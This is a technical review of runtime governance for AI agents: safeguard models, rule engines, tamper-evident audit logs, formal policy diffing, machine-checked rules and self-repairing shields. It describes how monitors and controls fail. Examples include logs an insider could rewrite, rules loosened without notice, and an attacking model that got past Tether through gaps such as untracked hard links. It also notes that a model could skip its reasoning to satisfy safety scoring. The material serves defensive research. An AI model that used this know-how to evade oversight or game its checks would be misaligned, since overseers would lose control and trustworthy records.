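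RUBAS also takes a weighted average of its parts, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. For harmful requests, the weights are 3 for tool choice, 0.5 for arguments and 2.5 for the response, and each part scores between −1 and 1. An agent that scores −1 on tool choice and 1 on the other two scores 0 overall, well above the minimum of −1. The researchers also had to subtract 0.6 for a final response with no reasoning, because a model could otherwise skip its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety items. Loye and colleagues advise combining the method with run-time monitoring and human confirmation of high-impact actions.

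### Training the safeguard instead

*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the safeguard, to judge an agent's runs without changing the agent. The safeguard receives short descriptions of about 30 sets of written rules, retrieves the full text of those that seem relevant, and decides whether the run was safe. A developer can therefore change the text of a rule without retraining the agent. The safeguard's reward depends on choosing the right rules and reaching the right verdict, so it gives the agent no incentive to trade one rule against another.

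During reinforcement learning, the share of cases in which the safeguard retrieved the right rules rose from 94.4 to 98.5 percent. Part of this gain may come from retrieving more rule sets, since the average per run rose from 1.9 to 3.2 and a retrieval counted as correct if it included the right set.

The main measure was F1, which combines the share of unsafe runs a model catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. RePolicy averaged 88.15 across six benchmarks, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 84.17. Supervised training on examples had already raised its average from 58.47 to 86.95, so reinforcement learning added only 1.20 points. On one benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, reinforcement learning lowered the score from 72.20 to 62.79.

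These scores are less impressive compared with a trivial baseline. A program that called every run unsafe would average 79.8, because almost three quarters of the test runs were unsafe and one benchmark contained no safe runs. On OpenAgentSafety, the same program would score 79.1, well above RePolicy.

On a separate validation set, RePolicy judged 89.8 percent of runs correctly, while another 6.8 percent were unsafe runs that it passed as safe. All the tests used recorded runs, so the safeguard never had to decide whether to interrupt an agent halfway through a task. Jiang and colleagues recommend against relying on it as the only means of enforcement in high-stakes uses.

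## Changing and auditing a specification: AgenticRei and related systems

Changing the rules that RePolicy's safeguard reads doesn't require retraining the agent, so a developer can easily correct a rule, but can just as easily loosen one without anybody noticing. Before a change takes effect, a reviewer needs to know what it will newly allow. An auditor may later need to know which rules were in force when an agent acted.

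*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes how bank staff can gradually relax an agent's confirmation requirements and raise its thresholds, until a cautious pilot project has authority that nobody decided to give it. In AgenticRei, the paper's prototype rule engine for language-model agents, such thresholds are part of the specification, so raising one leaves a record.

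### Permissions, duties and waivers

AgenticRei intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent. It reduces each one to a subject, an action and a resource, such as (payments agent, execute payment, payment 17), and adds facts such as the type of payment and the credentials the agent has presented. It then looks for matching rules. The rules are in Rei, a language based on deontic logic. The largest example in the paper comes to this in simplified notation:

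```
prohibit  pay           if the payment is high-value
permit    pay           if the treasury has approved
          with duty     report to FinCEN within 15 days
waive     the report    if the other party is exempt
priority  permit > prohibit
priority  waive > duty
default   deny
```

Suppose the agent requests a high-value payment and presents the treasury's approval. Both the prohibition and the permission match, and the priority line gives the permission precedence. AgenticRei releases the payment, tells the agent to report it to FinCEN (the US financial crimes agency) and starts tracking the deadline. If the other party is exempt, the waiver cancels the duty to report. Without the treasury's approval, only the prohibition matches, and AgenticRei denies the payment. It also denies an action if no rule matches or if the engine crashes or times out.

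AgenticRei can't make the agent file the report. If the deadline passes, it can only alert someone.

None of the printed rules permits an ordinary payment, so default deny blocks every small payment that the treasury hasn't approved. The rules also make the reporting duty depend on the treasury's approval, although the accompanying text ties it to the size of the payment. Joshi and colleagues present worked examples and timings (under 10 milliseconds per decision) but no benchmark. A benchmark might have exposed such errors.

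Rules can also refer to classes. For example, a ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results as soon as someone adds them to that class. Rule writers therefore don't have to list every kind of record, but editing a class definition can change what the agent may do even if the rules stay the same.

### What an audit record proves

For each decision, AgenticRei records the rule that matched, how long the decision took, who issued the agent's credentials, and a hash of the loaded rules. A hash is a short string computed from a file of any length. With a secure hash function, nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash.

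Suppose a customer disputes a payment from last March. The auditor computes the hash of each archived version of the rules and finds that version 2's hash matches the one in the record. If the record is genuine, the engine had loaded exactly that text. The hash can't be turned back into rules, so this works only if the organisation has kept every version.

The match doesn't show who approved version 2 or whether the engine applied it correctly. To check the engine, the auditor would have to rerun the decision with the same facts. AgenticRei logs the names of a request's attributes but not their values, which protects private data but makes an exact rerun impossible. The auditor should also check whether the hash covers the class definitions. If it doesn't, two records with the same hash could reflect different rules in practice.

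The log itself may also be false. AgenticRei only ever adds entries to it, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it is not tamper-evident. Someone with access to the storage could replace an entry and its hash.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A common remedy is to link the entries. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{entry}_i),$$

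where $\|$ means joining two strings. Changing entry 5 changes $h_5$ and every later hash. An auditor who noted the latest hash last week will see that it no longer fits. But if nobody outside has a copy of a hash, the person who changed the entry can recompute the whole chain. An attacker could also restore last month's log, which is consistent in itself but lacks the latest entries.

Omega, a system for running agents in the cloud, protects against both. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) assume that the cloud operator may be hostile. Omega runs inside a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, and it checks each tool call against rules outside the agent. It encrypts each log entry and numbers it from a trusted counter that only goes up, so an old copy of the log no longer matches the counter. The processor also signs a report of which software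 is running. A user can combine this report with measurements of the agent, the model and the rules to check that the log came from a genuine copy of Omega.

Bodea and colleagues verified the protocol behind these reports with an automated prover. However, their prototype lacks the hardware barrier that separates agents from the monitor, and they ran their performance tests without that barrier or the verified start-up.

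A log contains only what passes through the logger, so a log of tool calls could miss a network connection like ROME's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a single tamper-evident record that links each decision to what the network, identity, device and data controls did in response. An auditor could then check whether those controls enforced a refusal.

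### Adding one network permission

An audit finds a bad change after the fact. To catch it beforehand, a reviewer can compare the old and new rules automatically. Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon, makes this possible. It allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. Suppose version 1 of a coding agent's specification is

```
permit (principal == Agent::"coder",
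        action == Action::"connect",
        resource == Host::"packages");

forbid (principal, action == Action::"connect", resource)
  when { context.has_private_data };
```

and version 2 adds one permission, for a server with documentation:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"coder",
        action == Action::"connect",
        resource == Host::"docs");
```

Let $A(P)$ be the set of requests that the rules $P$ allow. The reviewer wants to know whether any request is in $A(P_2)$ but not in $A(P_1)$. Cedar's tools turn this question into a logical formula and pass it to a solver, which either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Here the formula simplifies to

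$$\text{agent} = \text{coder} \;\wedge\; \text{action} = \text{connect} \;\wedge\; \text{host} = \text{docs} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{private data}.$$

The solver returns an example in which the coder connects to the documentation server and has no private data. So version 2 allows something that version 1 refused, as its author intended.

To check whether the change allows anything else, the reviewer excludes the intended requests and runs the solver again. This time it finds nothing. If the author had forgotten to name the agent in the new rule, the solver would have returned a connection by another agent. Swapping the two versions in the question confirms that version 2 still allows everything version 1 allowed.

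Unlike a test suite, the solver covers every possible request. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the translation into logic as sound, complete and decidable, so the solver can always reach an answer, and that answer is correct. In an example from *Cedar* (2024), someone tidies up the rules of a to-do list application, and the solver's comparison shows that the new version accepts fewer requests than the old one. Adding one condition fixes this. But the solver can't determine whether the documentation server is safe to contact, because the only information it has about the server is a name.

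Comparing rules with their old version also doesn't help if the old version was wrong. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) compares them with written requirements instead. A reviewer, who may be a person or a language model, approves a small formal condition for each sentence of the requirements. The program uses these conditions to compute "floors" (requests the rules must allow) and "ceilings" (limits on what they may allow). When a requirement changes, only the affected sentences go back for review, and the program checks the new rules against the full recalculated set of floors and ceilings.

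In a test with 200 requirements, AutoCedar produced rules for 197, and 178 of those allowed exactly the same requests as an independent reference. The other 19 passed every check, but the target they were checked against was wrong or incomplete. Rules generated directly with the same model matched the reference in 132 cases.

Joshi and colleagues criticise Cedar because it has no duties and no priorities between particular rules. Cedar's simplicity also makes the comparison possible, and they say that Rei currently lacks this kind of analysis. It would be useful in Rei because one new priority line can turn a refusal into a permission without adding a "permit" rule that a reviewer could notice.

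### Changes that allow nothing new

A change that only removes permissions may not need a person's approval. Progent works this way, and Shi and colleagues report that only 6 percent of rule updates in their AgentDojo tests needed approval.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, give a stricter definition of such a "non-expanding" change. Their paper is a conformance profile, a list of requirements that a system must meet before it lets an agent carry out a high-risk action. It separates fixed root rules $K$ from operational rules $P$, which can add restrictions but never weaken the root rules. A change from $P_1$ to $P_2$ is non-expanding if

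$$A_\eta(K, P_2) \subseteq A_\eta(K, P_1) \quad \text{for every } \eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the user's intent, the evidence, the context and the time. Suppose version 1 allows transfers of up to €1,000, and version 2 allows €500 on weekdays and €2,000 at weekends. On a Tuesday the change looks like a restriction, but it fails the test because of Saturday. The new network permission fails too.

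Wu and colleagues warn that a higher version number or a longer list of rules doesn't establish that a change is non-expanding. Adding a rule doesn't expand the set of allowed actions if an action must satisfy the new rule as well as all the old ones, but deleting, replacing or reordering rules may expand it. The profile doesn't specify how to prove that every action allowed after a change was also allowed before it, but for rules in Cedar the solver could do it.

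Even a non-expanding change cancels earlier approvals. Suppose an agent gets approval for a transfer of €800 at 10:00, and the limit drops to €500 at 10:05. If the agent tries to use the approval at 10:10, the system must refuse and decide again under the new version. Wu and colleagues' small reference program passed all of its 49 checks, but the checks cover only one kind of financial transfer and don't show that the profile works in a real deployment.

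### Machine-checked rules

Some guarantees hold for every future version of a rule set, so nobody has to recheck them after each change. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) defines its rule language in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It proves that adding a permission never undoes an explicit denial, and that no local rule can bypass a rule set marked as required. The order of the rules makes no difference, and a refused action leaves the monitor's record of privileges and data labels unchanged.

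The theorem about denials does not cover requests that version 1 refused only by default. In the network example, no rule mentioned the documentation server before the change, so the new permission allows a connection without overriding any denial. The reviewer therefore still has to compare the versions.

Tether can also catch actions that a log of tool calls would miss. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, holds back network requests, and records the program's operating-system activity. It makes the changes permanent only if the rules permit every step. If the agent copies a secret file to `report.txt`, Tether labels `report.txt` secret too and blocks an upload that it would have allowed before the copy. Tether can follow the influence of private data inside a script, whereas FORGE follows it through an agent's messages and tool calls.

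Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24 main rules, including that secret data never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them. After editing the rules, the team can try to prove the same properties again. If a proof fails, they search for a sequence of actions that violates the property.

In tests on recorded runs of coding agents, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that involve background processes or databases, and attacks that depend on meaning, such as a malicious edit to a file the agent may change. The team had refined Tether's rules on runs from these benchmarks, so the error rates could be higher elsewhere. The proofs don't cover the program that translates system calls into actions. When another model tried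 to get past Tether, its success rate fell from 40 percent against an early version to zero two revisions later. The early successes came from gaps in the translation program, such as a failure to track hard links (second names for the same file).

### Replaying old logs under new rules

A solver finds every difference between two versions but doesn't identify which ones matter in daily work. To find those, an engineer can run the new rules on old requests. In the network example, last month's log might contain 40 refused connections to the documentation server. Version 2 would allow 38 of them and still refuse the other two, because the agent had private data when it made those requests.

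Replaying a decision requires everything the original depended on. Wu and colleagues therefore require each decision to commit to its exact rules, action, evidence, context and time, so that an independent program can reproduce the result and the reason for it. AgenticRei's records contain too little information for such a replay.

To develop Tether's rules, Sistla and colleagues had a language model propose a rule set, tried it on recorded runs to see where it blocked too much or too little, and used Lean to check that the seven properties still held.

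After the first decision that differs, though, the rest of a recorded run is a poor guide to what the agent would do under version 2. If version 2 had let the agent read the documentation, the agent's next commands would probably have been different, so the team would have to run it again to see what it does.

### A shield that rewrites its own rules

In all these systems, people can review a change before it takes effect. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that changes its own specification during operation when the environment violates an assumption in the specification.

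GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a part of temporal logic in which every specification has the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system guarantees the following". One test case is a pump in a mine:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{guarantee 1:}\quad & G(\text{high water} \rightarrow X\,\text{pump}) \\
\text{guarantee 2:}\quad & G(\text{methane} \rightarrow X\,\neg\text{pump}) \\
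\text{assumption:}\quad & G\,\neg(\text{high water} \wedge \text{methane})
\end{aligned}$$

If high water and methane occur together, the pump must be both on and off at the next step. The repair then goes like this:

1. A monitor detects that the assumption has failed and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. Here it drops the assumption.
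3. A second program checks whether any controller can still meet both guarantees. None can.
4. The learning program weakens guarantee 1 to $G(\text{high water} \wedge \neg\text{methane} \rightarrow X\,\text{pump})$, and the shield is recomputed from the new rules.

Logic alone doesn't determine which guarantee to weaken. Weakening guarantee 2 would also resolve the conflict, but the pump could then ignite the methane. The researchers considered this highly dangerous, so they weakened guarantee 1 instead. A specification that repairs itself therefore also needs priorities that someone has set in advance.

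The other test case is the submarine game *Seaquest*. The original specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it uses two once the level has fallen to 48. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the maximum depth of 92. With 30 units of oxygen it would make it at the old rate but not at the new one. The table gives the results after the environment changed:

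| Controller | Mine pump: episodes within the rules / reward | *Seaquest*: episodes within the oxygen rule / reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | 0% / −672 | 0% / 0 |
| Agent with the original shield | 0% / −747 | 0% / 0 |
| Agent with the repaired shield from the start | – | 100% / 75.6 |
| Agent with a shield repaired during operation | 100% / −765 | 100% / 58.8 |
| CPO | 1% / −780 | 100% / 20.0 |
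| Lagrangian method | 1% / −691 | 100% / 22.5 |
| Fixed controller with the repaired rules | 100% / −1,018 | – |

Repair clearly worked better than keeping a shield whose assumptions had failed. In the mine, the learning agent also earned more reward than a fixed controller that followed the same repaired rules. But the 100 percent for the mine pump refers to the rules after the repair had weakened them. In *Seaquest*, the measure covers only the oxygen rule, and the repair had dropped two goals of rescuing divers at certain depths. Pausing the agent during a repair is also easier in a game than in a real mine, which would keep filling with water.

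The program prints a record of each repair. For *Seaquest*, it lists the assumption that failed, the state at that moment (oxygen 48, depth 35), the assumption it removed, the failed check and the two goals it dropped. This explains the change well, but an auditor would also need the time, hashes of the old and new rules, the events that led to the repair, and the name of whoever authorised the program to drop those goals. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, the mine repair is an expanding change, because the new rules allow the pump to stay off during high water. Their profile would require a new decision under the new version, whereas the shield continues without one.

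### What a change does to a trained agent

An enforcement component can apply tighter rules immediately, but the agent may perform worse because it learned under the old ones. Pac-Man won only 13.9 percent of its games after the supervisor banned the power pellets. *Seaquest* allows a fairer comparison because one agent trained with the tighter shield from the start and another was given it only after training. The first earned an average reward of 75.6 and the second 58.8. With five training runs each and standard errors of 14 and 20, the difference could be due to chance.

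Loosening a rule may bring no gain at first. Suppose the delivery drone earns 10 for reaching its destination, with a discount factor of 0.95. The route around a restricted cell takes 12 steps and is worth $10 \cdot 0.95^{12} \approx 5.4$. If the owner lifts the restriction, an 8-step route worth about 6.6 becomes available. But the drone has never entered the cell, and if its estimated value for doing so is still zero, it keeps taking the detour. It tries the newly allowed action about once in 120 visits if it picks one of its six actions at random 5 percent of the time, and never if it has stopped exploring.

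A neural network's estimate for an untried action could be almost anything, including far too high, so lifting a ban can lead the agent into a situation it has not been trained on. Retraining the agent in a simulator before lifting the ban is safer.

Neufeld's experiment with permission to eat blue ghosts comes closest to testing this. Only the agent trained without the rules used the permission immediately, because it had already learned the value of eating a ghost. Training without restrictions therefore makes the rules easier to loosen later, but is practical only where violations during training do no harm.

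A new cost limit usually requires retraining, because the trained network has no input for the limit. An agent that observes the multiplier, as in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, could in principle adapt if it had trained over a wide enough range of multipliers. Trained agents can also break the rules when the environment changes. In the mine pump example, CPO and the Lagrangian method followed the rules in every training episode, but in only 1 percent of episodes after the environment changed.

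### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The Act's article on logging doesn't require a hash of the rules or tamper-evident storage, so a log could comply with its wording without showing an auditor which version of the rules was in force.

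A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment, so the provider of a self-repairing shield would have good reason to document in advance which rules the shield may weaken.

The Act's original text applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone running such a system in December 2026 would therefore need to check the dates in the Act as amended.
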